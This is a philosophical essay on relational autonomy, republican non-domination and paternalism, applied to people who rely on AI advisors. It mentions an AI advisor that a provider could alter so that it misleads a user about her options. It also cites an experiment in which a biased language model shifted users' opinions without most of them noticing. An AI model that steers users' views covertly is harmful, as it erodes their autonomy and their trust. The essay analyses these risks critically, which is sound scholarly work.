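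An AI advisor could provide some of this support. After years of conversation, Ana may have realised that the part of law she enjoyed most was explaining things to nervous clients. People often need a friend's help to see such things, and we do not usually think that makes their insights less their own.

Dependence can support people without subordinating them, even if it never ends. Some good support does become unnecessary, as a piano teacher's does when the pupil learns to judge her own playing. But friends go on needing each other, and a man with a disability may always need an assistant to get about. He can still be autonomous if the assistant takes him where *he* wants to go.

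Mackenzie's conditions suggest a better answer. Dependence is supportive when it maintains or strengthens a person's skills and her trust in her own judgment, when the helper treats her as the one who decides, and when she can disagree with the helper or turn elsewhere without losing anything essential. It becomes subordinating when it wears down her skills or self-trust, or puts important parts of her life under someone else's control.

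A single relationship can pass one part of this test and fail the other. A violin teacher may greatly improve a pupil's musical judgment while having sole power to end the scholarship that pays for her food and rent. Similarly, Ana's advisor may have helped her to think more clearly about her life, but the provider still has power over it that she cannot check. Whether the help was good and whether the power is harmless are separate questions.

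For the same reason, relational theorists need not give up independence as a goal. Nedelsky calls it an illusion, since everyone depends on other people. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Marilyn Friedman replies that a relational theory can accommodate independence, and that members of subordinated groups in particular may have reason to want it. For example, a wife who relies on her husband in many ways can still want her own income.

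### Competence and authenticity in AI decision support

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply part of this framework to AI decision support, in which a person uses an AI system's output in making her own decision. They acknowledge, citing Mackenzie, that autonomy may have several dimensions, but they address only self-governance and its two conditions, competence and authenticity.

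Competence with a tool requires knowing when to rely on it and when to check it. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, and radiologists learn the signs that a scan is going wrong. AI systems mostly give no such warning, so users may feel certain when they should be doubtful.

Buijsman and colleagues also fear that competence will decline over time. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided. In another, students reviewing each other's work gave better feedback with an AI tool, but their feedback became shorter and more generic when the researchers removed it. The study did not measure long-term effects, but the students seem to have become dependent on the tool without learning what a good teacher would have taught them.

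Much depends on which tasks the system leaves to the person. Drivers who supervise a self-driving car react more slowly the more they trust it. When the car only nudges the steering wheel and adjusts the pedal pressure, the driver still does the driving and reacts as fast as before. Buijsman and colleagues therefore recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of having them correct a machine. An advisor that drew out Ana's reasons would fit that recommendation better than one that drafted her decision and asked her to approve it.

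Buijsman and colleagues worry that people's values may change without their noticing. They propose that a change can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They draw on a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a language model biased towards one side. The participants' posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, tended to follow the model's bias. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30 per cent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that such shifts could add up over years of use, but the experiment did not test this, since it measured opinions shortly after a single task. They consider the danger worse than a loss of skill, because a person may regain a skill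 once the system is removed but still not know which of her values are really hers.

They also argue that losses of autonomy can stay within one domain, because the skills and values involved are often specific to one activity. A doctor who has lost confidence in her unaided diagnoses may be as good as ever at managing her money. Some confined losses may be worth accepting. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better code with an assistant than she did alone, and few people regret losing their skill at mental arithmetic to calculators. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about losing control over one's decisions and values.

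The loss could plausibly stay within one domain when the AI helps with coding or diagnosis, but this is less plausible for an advisor like Ana's. Conversations about her career are also about how much money matters, what she owes her family and what makes work worthwhile. A change in her views on these would affect far more than her choice of job. Buijsman and colleagues themselves mention recent research suggesting that AI use weakens critical thinking. If that is right, some of the loss would affect users in every domain.

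Their account does not distinguish Ana from Bea, because lost skills and unnoticed shifts in values are changes in the user, and the two women have changed in the same ways. Bea is better protected against future shifts caused by changes to her advisor, since her provider has to announce those changes. Her power to switch advisors protects her much less against losing skills, because switching will not restore her ability to think through a decision on her own if she loses it.

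## Republican freedom: why unused power counts

Republican philosophers have explained in more detail than Oshana or Mackenzie why a power should matter even when nobody uses it. The best known of them, Philip Pettit, has been revising his account since the 1990s.

### The kindly master

A slave in ancient Rome with a kind master might choose his own work, keep what he earned and worship as he liked, without the master ever interfering. Roman republicans still considered such a slave unfree, and Pettit (2024) agrees with them in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. The slave can do as he wants only because his master allows it. If the master's mood changed, he could start interfering, and the slave could do nothing to stop him.

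Pettit thinks a wife is in a similar position if the law gives her husband powers she lacks, and so is a worker whose employer can fire her at will. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) describes an employer who could fire people for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time, which in Pettit's terms gives them latitude but not liberty.

Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to open doors. On his view, a person is free in a choice if nobody has closed any of the doors in front of her, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one whenever he liked. Even a doorkeeper who never touches a door has "standby" control over where she goes.

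Pettit's theory is about *social* freedom, which depends on how a person stands in relation to other people. It is not a theory of autonomy or authenticity, and Pettit sets aside free will and the kind of freedom that a weak-willed person lacks. He would call the kindly master's slave unfree even if the slave had excellent self-control and endorsed all his own desires.

### What counts as domination

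In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination in three parts. One person dominates another to the extent that he:

- has the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit uses "interfere" broadly. According to *Domination and Subordination*, someone can interfere in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresentation is the most relevant to AI advisors. A provider that altered Ana's advisor could mislead her about the teaching courses while leaving all of them open to her.

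In 1997 Pettit called power "arbitrary" when nothing forced its holder to take account of the interests and ideas of the people affected. Some readers took the word to mean "unjustified", which would make the definition depend on a moral judgement about how someone uses his power. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit had replaced the word with "uncontrolled" by *On the People's Terms* (2012). The new word involves no such judgement, since even a wise and fair master has uncontrolled power if his slaves have no check on him.

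Conversely, someone can interfere without dominating. Simpson gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on his terms. If she made him wait for his own good rather than because he had asked her to, she would dominate him, even if she were right about his health.

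The friend's conscience would not be enough to protect him, because she could act against it. Pettit therefore requires an external check on the powerful party. He makes an exception for inner obstacles that make someone truly unable to act, as a phobia might.

Domination also requires the powerful person to know that he has the means to interfere. Someone who has the means but doesn't realise it cannot interfere at will, so he does not yet dominate anyone. The dominated person need not know about the power. If she finds out years later that someone had such power over her, Pettit thinks she will rightly conclude that she was less than fully free at the time.

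### Contestation and the eyeball test

Few people can control a large institution the way the drinker controls his friend. Pettit argued in *Republicanism* that they must instead be able to contest its decisions effectively. A tenant who can challenge an eviction before an independent tribunal has some control over her landlord's power, but she has none if she can only write him a letter, even if he usually relents.

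In his 2026 paper, Pettit combines contestation with elections and the rule of law, and offers a "tough-luck test" for whether such a system gives people enough control. Suppose the state decides to build a prison behind a woman's house. The system passes if she has good reason to think the decision was just bad luck, because the proper procedure would have produced it even if no official had wanted to harm her. It fails if an official could have picked her street because he disliked her.

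Pettit uses the "eyeball test" for relations between citizens. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason, not on how they feel, so a timid person may pass despite being afraid of everyone, and a slave who is defiant and unafraid still fails.

The test applies to a limited set of basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, religion and movement, and the freedom to change jobs. It does not require perfect protection. Nobody needs a law against trivial penalties, and fear of disgrace is sometimes enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

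Domination also comes in degrees. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit lists several ways one person's power over a choice can vary. The power may be lasting, like a husband's legal authority, or depend on a lucky opportunity, like a mugger's. The holder may use it or not, and may find interfering more or less congenial. He may be able to remove an option altogether or only to penalise or misrepresent it, and interfering may have no consequences for him or carry some risk. Pettit does not combine these into a score and is more interested in whether people have the *status* of free persons. Two people can share that status equally even if only one can afford to travel by private plane.

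### The rival view: only the probability counts

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that the kindly master's slave is usually less free than other people, but give a different reason. Boccacci explains in *Domination and Freedom* (2023) that they measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her, now and in the future, and weight the future ones by the probability that nobody will prevent them.

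A highwayman's threat, "your money or your life", shows why combinations matter. His victim can still keep her money or her life, but not both. Likewise, a slave may be able to insult his master but not to insult him *and* escape a whipping. There is also usually some chance that even a kind master will interfere one day. Both facts reduce the slave's overall freedom, even if power as such is given no weight.

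Kramer tests the republican view with the example of a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to subjugate her whole village. She loathes the idea of interfering with anyone and leaves to live alone in the hills, so the chance that she will ever use her power is effectively zero. Kramer finds it hard to believe that the giant makes the villagers unfree.

Pettit's exception for phobias suggests a partial reply. If the giant could not bring herself to interfere, she would lack the power to do so at will, and the villagers would be free. But if she merely prefers solitude, a republican has to say that she dominates them. The republican can soften this uncomfortable result only by adding, as Pettit does in *Domination and Subordination*, that when someone has power over us we can worry about both the probability of interference and the power itself. The villagers have practically no reason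 to worry about interference, so even on Pettit's view their complaint is much weaker than that of someone whose master has a temper.

### Two advisors compared

The two views can disagree about which of two people is freer. Suppose Cora and Dee each let an AI advisor submit their applications for teaching courses. Carter and Kramer count only prevention as a loss of freedom, so in this example the advisor steers by holding back an application until the deadline has passed, which closes an option.

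Cora's provider could make her advisor do this at will, and she has no check on it. There is a 1 per cent chance that it will do so this year. Dee has made a rule that her advisor must hold back for a week anything she writes after midnight, because she has regretted decisions made at that hour. She can change the rule at a week's notice, and an independent body will hear her complaint if the advisor misapplies it. There is a 5 per cent chance that she will lose a place this year because of the rule.

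| | Cora | Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advisor blocks her application | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that she can apply if she tries | 99% | 95% |
| Who sets the terms for blocking it | The provider | Dee |
| Freer on the probability view | Yes | No |
| Freer on the republican view | No | Yes |

Out of a thousand people in Cora's position, about ten would lose a place, compared with fifty in Dee's. If nothing else differs between them, the probability view counts Cora as freer. A republican counts Dee as freer, because the only interference she faces is on her own terms, while Cora can apply only as long as her provider lets her. Cutting Cora's risk to 0.1 per cent would make her even freer on the probability view, but her provider would still dominate her.

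A republican wouldn't have to advise everyone to choose Dee's advisor. Pettit also cares about the probability of interference, so he could tell someone who badly needs a place this year to take the smaller risk. He says non-domination need not be the only value we care about.

The reversal also depends on counting Dee's rule against her freedom. Pettit assumes in his 2024 chapter that a hindrance does not reduce a person's freedom if it is subject to her own will. A probability theorist who accepted this assumption could ignore Dee's 5 per cent, and then Dee would be freer on both views. The two sides would still disagree about someone like Cora whose risk was zero.

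### Flattery and changed desires

Pettit's best-known argument against rival theories of freedom starts with Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is unfree only if something stops her from doing what she wants. Berlin objected that this view would let a prisoner free himself by learning to love his cell. The door would still be locked, so freedom must depend on all his options, not only the one he prefers.

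Pettit thinks Berlin's own view has a similar flaw. IEET's *Freedom*, an online summary of the argument, explains that if freedom requires only that nobody interferes, the prisoner can free himself by charming the guard into leaving the door unlocked. Pettit finds this just as absurd, and Simpson quotes him denying that people can become free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

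The point about changed desires doesn't work against Carter and Kramer. Suppose a master would stop his slave nine times out of ten if she tried to leave. She comes to like the house and never tries, so he never stops her. Their measure of freedom depends on what would happen if she tried, and she would still probably fail, so changing what she wants doesn't make her any freer.

The point about flattery is stronger, but Carter and Kramer can answer much of it. A slave who must keep flattering her master to avoid interference cannot both speak her mind and be left alone, so she is still less free than someone who need not flatter anyone.

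The hard case is a slave who charms her master so well that he becomes devoted to her for life, and she can be as rude as she likes without risk. Carter and Kramer have to say that she has become much freer, while Pettit would say that she has only become luckier. Anyone who already agrees with Pettit about the kindly master will find Carter and Kramer's answer absurd, but others may reply that talking a guard into unlocking a door is a good way of getting out. So the argument is decisive against Hobbes, but against Carter and Kramer it mostly restates the original disagreement.

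### Possible coalitions

Simpson accepts for the sake of argument that a kindly master makes his slave unfree, and argues that no one could then be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two can together. If one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson argues that the slave would still depend on his masters' goodwill if all three were kind, since it would still make sense for him to stay on good terms with them.

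His real-world parallel comes from rural India, where, in living memory, mobs lynched Dalits, formerly called "untouchables", for using a well that higher castes also used. He imagines a strong young Dalit with a knife, who could fight off one attacker but not several. Over time the man's neighbours sincerely reject the caste system, and he now draws water without thinking of danger. Only their convictions have changed. But Pettit says that the good convictions of powerful people do not make anyone free, so the man's neighbours still seem to dominate him. The same would be true of everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals.

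Pettit also cannot simply deny that uncoordinated people have joint powers, because he relies on such powers himself. On his account, citizens avoid domination by the state because together they can resist it, if necessary by revolution, which no citizen can carry out alone. Simpson argues that if scattered citizens have the power to resist the state, scattered neighbours also have the power to attack the man at the well.

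In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, or it may only be possible *that* an agent with that power will come to exist. Only the first is domination, while the second is a risk that people should worry about in proportion to its probability.

A group that has not yet acted together can still dominate someone, but only if its members know they would support one another. Pettit's example is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the others would back him if he told a customer to get out. The reformed villagers do not expect such support, so they do not form a group with power over the man at the well.

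Pettit also denies that citizens who can restrain the state must be able to persecute a fellow citizen. He distinguishes bodies that can make new plans, like a local council, from teams that can only carry out plans they already have. Voters and protesters already have plans for choosing representatives and challenging the government, but none for persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this does not give them a joint power to attack cyclists.

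Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) makes a similar objection, argues that the people could stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the state does not include a plan for everyone to stop checking it.

These replies successfully defend republican freedom against the claim that it is impossible, but they have a drawback. A single master's kindness makes no difference to whether his slave is free, yet a whole village's kindness helps to explain why no group with power over the Dalit exists. Pettit can rightly say that the single master needs nobody's help. But he ends up treating possible coalitions much as Carter and Kramer treat all power, as a matter of probability.

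The objection barely applies to Ana's provider, which is already an organised company that can make plans and carry them out. It can alter her advisor without first forming a coalition.

### Less freedom, or freedom of less value?

Boccacci offers a compromise. He agrees with Carter and Kramer about how much freedom a person has, but admits that domination sometimes leaves that amount unchanged or even increases it. For example, an unskilled slave with a generous master might have more options than she would have as a destitute free woman. Boccacci argues that domination still reduces the *quality* of her freedom, meaning its value to her.

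One reason a master's unused power matters is that his slave can't plan. Suppose she can have lunch now and coffee later, which is worth 20 points to her, or coffee now and lunch later, which is worth 17. Lunch first is better if she can count on being free later. But her master may call her away, and then she gets only 5 points for an early lunch or 7 for an early coffee. She should therefore have coffee first if the chance of being left alone is below 40 per cent. If she can't estimate that chance, she may choose badly even on a day when he never calls.

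Boccacci adds that basic liberties normally help make someone a free citizen and support her self-respect, but do neither when she has them only by a master's permission. A wider choice also means less to her. If her master lets her choose from four kinds of fruit instead of two, he still decides what she can choose from.

Boccacci thinks this approach has an advantage over republicanism, which he says treats everyone under domination as equally unfree. That is unfair to Pettit, whose 2024 chapter lists many ways in which domination can vary. Boccacci's own view also has trouble with the gentle giant. He wants to say that she does not harm the villagers' freedom, but he also says that being subject to arbitrary power is enough to deny someone the status of a free citizen, and the villagers are subject to the giant's power.

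Boccacci challenges republicans to find a case of domination that reduces neither the quantity nor the quality of someone's freedom. Ana is a good candidate if the chance of interference is negligible. She has never thought about her provider's power, so it has not upset her plans or damaged her self-respect. If her freedom is worth less than Bea's, it must be because she has part of it only by permission. Boccacci can say that, but then he is relying on the same feature that republicans say makes her less free. In practice, Ana would have much the same complaint on either view.

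### Kolodny: power or inferiority?

Kolodny's main challenge to Pettit, as Pettit reports it, is that the slave's deeper complaint is about being someone's inferior, which Kolodny calls subordination. A person can be subordinate because someone has power over her, but also because she has less power than others over third parties, or because people give her less regard for no good reason.

Subordination differs from domination in several other respects. It requires a real relationship in which the stronger party uses or welcomes its greater power, or the weaker party submits to that power, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. It holds only between individual human beings; Kolodny considers it a category mistake to rank a person below a company or a state. It is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if something "tempers" it, for example if it is brief, limited in scope or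 easy to escape.

Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about what happens in a merely possible world. Pettit replies that power is a fact about the actual world. A loaded gun differs from an empty one even if nobody ever fires it, and a master who could sell his slave likewise differs from a neighbour who could not. Kolodny himself accepts that having power over someone is partly a matter of what one can do to her.

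Pettit's strongest argument concerns Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora's subordination could end without any change in the law. It would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards her and regret having the power, or for Nora to refuse to submit. Pettit adds that if a change of attitude is enough, Nora can be to blame for her own subordination when she fails to stand up to her husband. A republican would say instead that the law has to change, because it gives Torvald the power whatever either of them feels about it.

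This argument will persuade people who think that Nora still has a complaint against the law when Torvald is at his best. Kolodny need not agree that this complaint is serious. It is hard to settle the matter by thinking about slavery, because a slave is poor, despised and afraid as well as under someone's power.

Ana's case separates these things more clearly. She does not fear her provider or feel grateful to it, and nobody looks down on her. The provider is a company, so by Kolodny's standards it cannot be her superior. He might look for a superior among the people who run it, as he does with the officials of a state, but Ana has no real relationship with them and has not submitted to anyone. If she has a complaint, it is about power alone. Anyone who thinks she has one therefore has a reason to prefer Pettit's theory to Kolodny's, and anyone who disagrees has a reason for the opposite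 preference.

### The republican verdict on Ana and Bea

Ana's provider could make her advisor misrepresent her options, which Pettit counts as interference. The provider knows it has this power, and nothing outside the company restrains it. One of the choices at stake, whether to change her occupation, is on Pettit's list of basic liberties. So the provider dominates Ana in that choice, even though it has always treated her well. The same reasoning would apply if a friendly superintelligence held this power.

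How badly the company dominates her is a separate question. Its power is lasting, and it could use that power at little risk, since Ana would not notice. But it can only mislead her about teaching courses, not close them, and she can check what the advisor tells her with a friend or a school. The eyeball test is also awkward to apply. If Ana knew the facts, she would have good reason to be wary of her advisor, but it is less clear that she would have reason to defer to the company. The case that Ana lacks the status of a free person is therefore weaker than the case that she is less free in choosing her career. The case about her status would be stronger if she relied on the advisor for most of what she knew about her options.

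Bea has more control than Ana, mainly because she hears about a change to her advisor beforehand and can leave in an afternoon. Her right to object gives her little control by itself, because the provider could hear her objection and go ahead anyway. If a court or regulator enforces the duty to tell her, the provider cannot change her advisor without giving her a chance to leave first. But if the duty were only a company policy that the provider could drop without telling her, Bea would depend on its goodwill much as Ana does.

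When the duty is enforced, republicans would say that Bea is freer than Ana. Carter and Kramer would agree only if Ana's provider were more likely to interfere than Bea's, which it may well be, since nothing stops it. If both providers were equally likely to interfere and the women's options were otherwise the same, Carter and Kramer would call the women equally free. A republican would still call Ana less free, without implying anything about whether her wish to teach is less her own.

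## The case against making social conditions part of autonomy

Unlike republicans, Oshana and some other relational theorists make social conditions such as non-domination part of autonomy itself. Their critics mostly share their concern about oppression and agree that people depend on one another, but they think this definition is unfair to some people and leaves others unprotected.

### An ideal that people may reject

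Christman accepts that selves are socially formed and that oppression usually damages autonomy. He attributes this damage to oppression's effect on the mind. In a passage from Christman's 2009 book, quoted in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism* (Stoljar, 2017), he says that the victims cannot see themselves, without alienation, as even part authors of the social story they are living in. He thinks someone can be autonomous within an unequal relationship if it does not affect her in this way.

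Christman (2004), in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves*, objects to making the right social relations a defining condition of autonomy. As Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, summarises his argument, theorists who do this start with a picture of an autonomous life, work out which options that life needs, and conclude that anyone without them lacks autonomy. But that picture is a moral ideal, in Oshana's case one of equality and independence, and people can reject it.

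Under Oshana's conditions, the monk who could leave his order only by becoming destitute and friendless no longer governs his life. But he may not want an easier way out, since a vow he could easily withdraw would mean less to him. Christman could say that the monk governs his life very well, because he has considered equality and independence and thinks other things matter more.

Christman calls theories like Oshana's perfectionist because they treat certain values as valid even for people who don't endorse them. He is a political liberal, meaning he thinks the state should stay neutral between reasonable views of how to live. He wants a conception of autonomy that such a state could use, so the conception cannot assume one side's values. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that the struggle against oppression needs a framework that "leaves the most room for disparate voices".

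The objection also applies to AI advisors. Suppose Ana learned how much power her provider has and did not mind, because she prefers an advisor that improves without needing her approval for each change. Oshana would still judge her the same way. Christman could object that Oshana has overruled Ana on a question about which reasonable people disagree.

Stoljar replies that "perfectionism" can mean any of three claims:

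- some things are objectively good, whether or not people want them;
- individuals ought to promote those goods;
- the state ought to promote them.

Christman's argument depends on the claim about the state, because only that claim conflicts with political neutrality. But constitutively relational theories imply at most that some things are objectively good. Someone can believe that learning music is objectively worthwhile and still think the state should leave it alone. Stoljar adds that Oshana could even state her theory as the conditional claim that if we care about autonomy, we must also care about some form of equality, because people lack practical control over their lives without it.

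Stoljar also argues that a state can take sides without disrespecting anyone. A workplace committee can decide against some of its members and still respect them, by hearing each of them and letting them answer objections. A judge likewise has to rule against somebody. In both cases, respect depends on the procedure rather than the result.

Finally, Stoljar thinks Christman is no more neutral than his opponents. Christman requires that nothing distort a person's reflection, and he counts a lack of basic education as a distortion. This requirement is controversial in a society that disapproves of educating girls.

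Stoljar's distinction answers the charge that these theories commit us to a meddling state. Her point about education is less convincing because, as she acknowledges, schooling matters to Christman only as a cause. A girl who learned to think critically from her grandmother could pass his test without going to school. But the monk cannot meet Oshana's conditions by thinking harder, because they concern his social circumstances.

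He might not mind failing to meet the conditions for autonomy, and could say he is glad to have given up authority over his life. Whether calling him non-autonomous wrongs him depends on the consequences of that judgment, which Khader argues are substantial.

### What the concept is for

Khader begins with feminists' conflicting intuitions about autonomy. Some regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy. Others regard her as a central example of diminished autonomy, a view for which Khader cites Oshana's 2015 essay *Is Social-Relational Autonomy a Plausible Ideal?* More examples will not settle this disagreement, so Khader asks what feminists need the concept for. Her answer is that they need it to describe a kind of character worth developing and to identify people whose decisions should not be overridden for their own good.

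Khader judges theories by how well they would serve these purposes in the actual, unjust world. She criticizes theories on which autonomy requires better social conditions than oppressed people have, including Oshana's, Mackenzie's and Stoljar's more recent theory.

To test them as ideals of character, Khader describes Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, keeps to a certain body shape, buys expensive clothes and asserts her interests only indirectly, so that colleagues don't see her as aggressive. This helps her get better cases and promotions, but it may reinforce the expectation that women, and women of colour in particular, should do such things. She can't easily protect her career and oppose that norm at the same time.

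Suppose Lydia tries to live up to an ideal of autonomy that includes social conditions. A social condition is not an action, so the ideal gives her no guidance unless we add that she should use certain opportunities, which depend on the theory. Maud Gauthier-Chung thinks the autonomy that matters in politics consists entirely of opportunities, and specifies them by what is available and valued in a given society. In Lydia's society, professional success is such an opportunity, and straightening her hair helps her achieve it. By following the ideal, she would therefore comply with the oppression it should help women resist.

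Oshana sets a higher standard that includes freedom from domination. Lydia does not meet it, so the most she can do is act as though she did. She could stop managing her colleagues' reactions, but she would probably lose promotions. A woman who reports sexual harassment as though nobody would retaliate risks more, because she may lose her job. Her sacrifice may also achieve little, because norms usually change only when many people act together.

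Khader's argument works only against theories that offer an ideal of character, and it is doubtful that her targets do. She admits that Gauthier-Chung's does not. Oshana does think autonomous people are more likely to question their oppression, but her theory mainly describes the position of someone whose life others do not control. Similarly, freedom of movement requires an unlocked door, but it does not follow that a prisoner should try to walk through a locked one. Oshana can say that Lydia should do whatever is wisest in her circumstances, and that the people with power over her should change those circumstances. Still, the theory would give Lydia little guidance about what to do at work.

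### Who loses protection

Paternalism means interfering with someone, without her consent, for her own good. Christman (2014), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism applies to people, such as a feverish man trying to walk out into the snow, whose judgement is temporarily impaired and who would agree to the interference once they recovered. Hard paternalism overrides people who are not impaired and will never agree. Liberals generally reject hard paternalism, usually because it violates the person's autonomy.

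Respect for autonomy is a reason to let people run their own lives, but it protects only people who have autonomy. If autonomy requires decent social conditions, oppressed people have less of it simply because they are oppressed. Khader concludes that they would then have a weaker claim to run their own lives than the people who oppress them. That would support a belief many powerful people already hold, that women or the poor need someone else to decide for them.

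Coercion could also become a way of giving people autonomy. If a woman lacks autonomy because she has too few options, then forcing better ones on her makes her more autonomous by definition. Oshana accepts something close to this. Khader quotes her as saying that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve the autonomy that a competent person's own conduct threatens.

Khader also worries about hidden losses. If opportunities and the ability to live by one's own values are parts of a single good, a gain in one can seem to make up for a loss in the other. Uma Narayan's account of the Pirzadi women illustrates this risk. They veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors partly because the women are visibly pure. An outsider might want to close the shrine to free them from the veil. The women would nominally gain options, but they could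 have told him that they would lose their income.

Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, adds the case of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry a man her parents propose. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. A policymaker who assumes she is not really deciding for herself has little reason to ask why she is leaving. He may never learn that the trouble is a lack of jobs, or violence at the school. So he may spend money on raising girls' aspirations, or deny small loans to girls who leave, which could make her life worse. Khader also wants to end early school leaving, but she thinks anyone who ignores the girl's reasons will probably do it badly.

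Some people do misuse relational theories, although a theorist could fairly reply that she is not responsible for every misuse of her theory. Khader quotes a 2018 collection, *Personal Autonomy in Plural Societies*, whose editors report that some people infer from relational theories that women's "bad" choices do not deserve respect.

### Reflection and answerability

Someone who accepts these objections can still hold a relational theory. Marilyn Friedman and Andrea Westlund give other people an important role in autonomy without requiring that an autonomous person have a good social position.

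For Friedman, a choice is autonomous if it reflects wants and values that the person cares about deeply and has endorsed on reflection. The theory is causally relational because other people help or hinder a person in learning to reflect. It sets no standard for the person's circumstances, so it allows that a wife may autonomously stay with an abusive husband.

Westlund thinks endorsement is not enough for autonomy, since the Deferential Wife endorses her deference. An autonomous person must also be ready to answer for her commitments when someone questions them. The questioner need not accept her reasons, so a woman can autonomously hold to norms that subordinate her. The Deferential Wife fails this requirement because she has no point of view of her own. If a friend asks why she always gives way, she can only report what her husband thinks.

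Khader excludes Westlund from her criticism because Westlund requires only that a person be ready to answer for herself, which she can be even if nobody around her will listen. If Westlund required actual listeners, people could take away a woman's autonomy just by ignoring her, and Khader's objections would apply.

Christman makes a similar argument about recognition. He describes a runaway slave in the American South before the Civil War, living among people who regard her as subhuman. She has internalised the respect of her own community and shows great courage and self-determination in making her way to freedom. A theorist who thought autonomy required recognition from the people around her would have to call her non-autonomous.

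Friedman and Westlund would agree about many users of AI advisors. Suppose a woman changes her diet because her AI advisor recommended it. She may be able to explain the evidence, or only to say that the advisor's health advice has been good for three years. Either way, she can be autonomous on both theories, because trust in a reliable expert can be her own reason for acting.

Friedman and Westlund would disagree about a user who has decided, after long reflection, to follow her AI advisor in everything. When her sister asks why she is moving abroad, she repeats the advisor's explanation, and when her sister objects, she asks the advisor what to reply. Friedman has to count her as autonomous if following the advisor really expresses what she cares about. Westlund would doubt that she is autonomous, because she never answers for herself.

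Someone who has never thought about why she follows her advisor may count as more autonomous on Westlund's theory than on Friedman's. If she gives sensible reasons as soon as her sister asks, and takes her sister's objections seriously, she is ready to answer for the habit even though she has not yet reflected on it.

Neither theory distinguishes Ana from Bea, whose minds are the same.

### May others take Ana's advisor away?

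Suppose Ana's sister knows her password and is thinking of deleting her account for her own good. She might argue as follows:

1. It is wrong to override an adult's choice for her own good only if she is autonomous.
2. People are not autonomous if important parts of their lives are under someone else's uncontrolled power.
3. Important parts of Ana's life are under her provider's uncontrolled power.
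4. So it is not wrong to override Ana's choice to keep her advisor.

Bea's sister could not use this argument, although Bea keeps her advisor for the same reasons Ana keeps hers. If Ana consults her advisor only about her career, Oshana's theory implies that her autonomy is just somewhat diminished. But Christman points out that the prohibition on paternalism cannot vary by degree, so someone would have to set a threshold of autonomy below which it no longer applies, and people who rely heavily on AI advisors could fall below that threshold.

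Khader's points about oppression do not apply directly to Ana, because nobody thinks that lawyers in general cannot manage their own affairs. Holroyd's more general objection, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, does apply. She argues that a theory that requires an agent to stand in certain relations to others, whatever those relations are, cannot identify the people we ought to protect from hard paternalism.

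One of Christman's examples suggests an even worse result. Irina has escaped from forced prostitution in a foreign country, and an aid worker fears that she will go back to the brothel. If autonomy requires recognition from others, the aid worker could make Irina non-autonomous by treating her with contempt, and so remove the objection to overriding her. Similarly, if autonomy requires non-domination, the power Ana's provider has over her would make her non-autonomous, and the provider could then steer her for her own good without violating her autonomy. A theory of autonomy should not imply that a company can remove people's protection by dominating them.

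Defenders of relational theories can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the argument's first premise. According to Khader, Mackenzie says that rationality, not autonomy, protects people from coercive paternalism, and Oshana sometimes appeals to negative freedom (freedom from interference). Khader finds these answers ad hoc because liberals usually value non-interference for letting people live autonomously.

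Khader is too quick here. Narayan proposes a minimal standard that normal adults meet if they have no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is coercing them outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a standard may suit questions about paternalism, even though it overlooks much of what oppression does to people. We can reasonably use one standard to decide whose choices to respect and another to decide whose circumstances to improve. Doctors, for example, let a patient who understands her illness refuse an operation without first asking whether she could afford to leave her husband. Ana clearly meets Narayan's standard, so her sister should leave the account alone.

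### Changing the conditions instead

Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, defends theories like Oshana's more directly. He concedes that they are perfectionist, but so "thinly" that it should not concern us. He denies that they are paternalist and claims that they are necessarily opposed to the kind of power paternalism needs. Some critics complain that on these theories many people have much less autonomy than we usually think. Humphries answers that this is "a problem for the world rather than the theory", and that people do lack autonomy in surprising but plausible ways.

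His point about power is good. To delete Ana's account, her sister must use a power over Ana that Ana does not control. If such power reduces autonomy, the deletion cannot be purely a gain, because it would free Ana from one dominator by subjecting her to another. Nor could the provider excuse steering Ana, since it would be using the very power that makes her non-autonomous.

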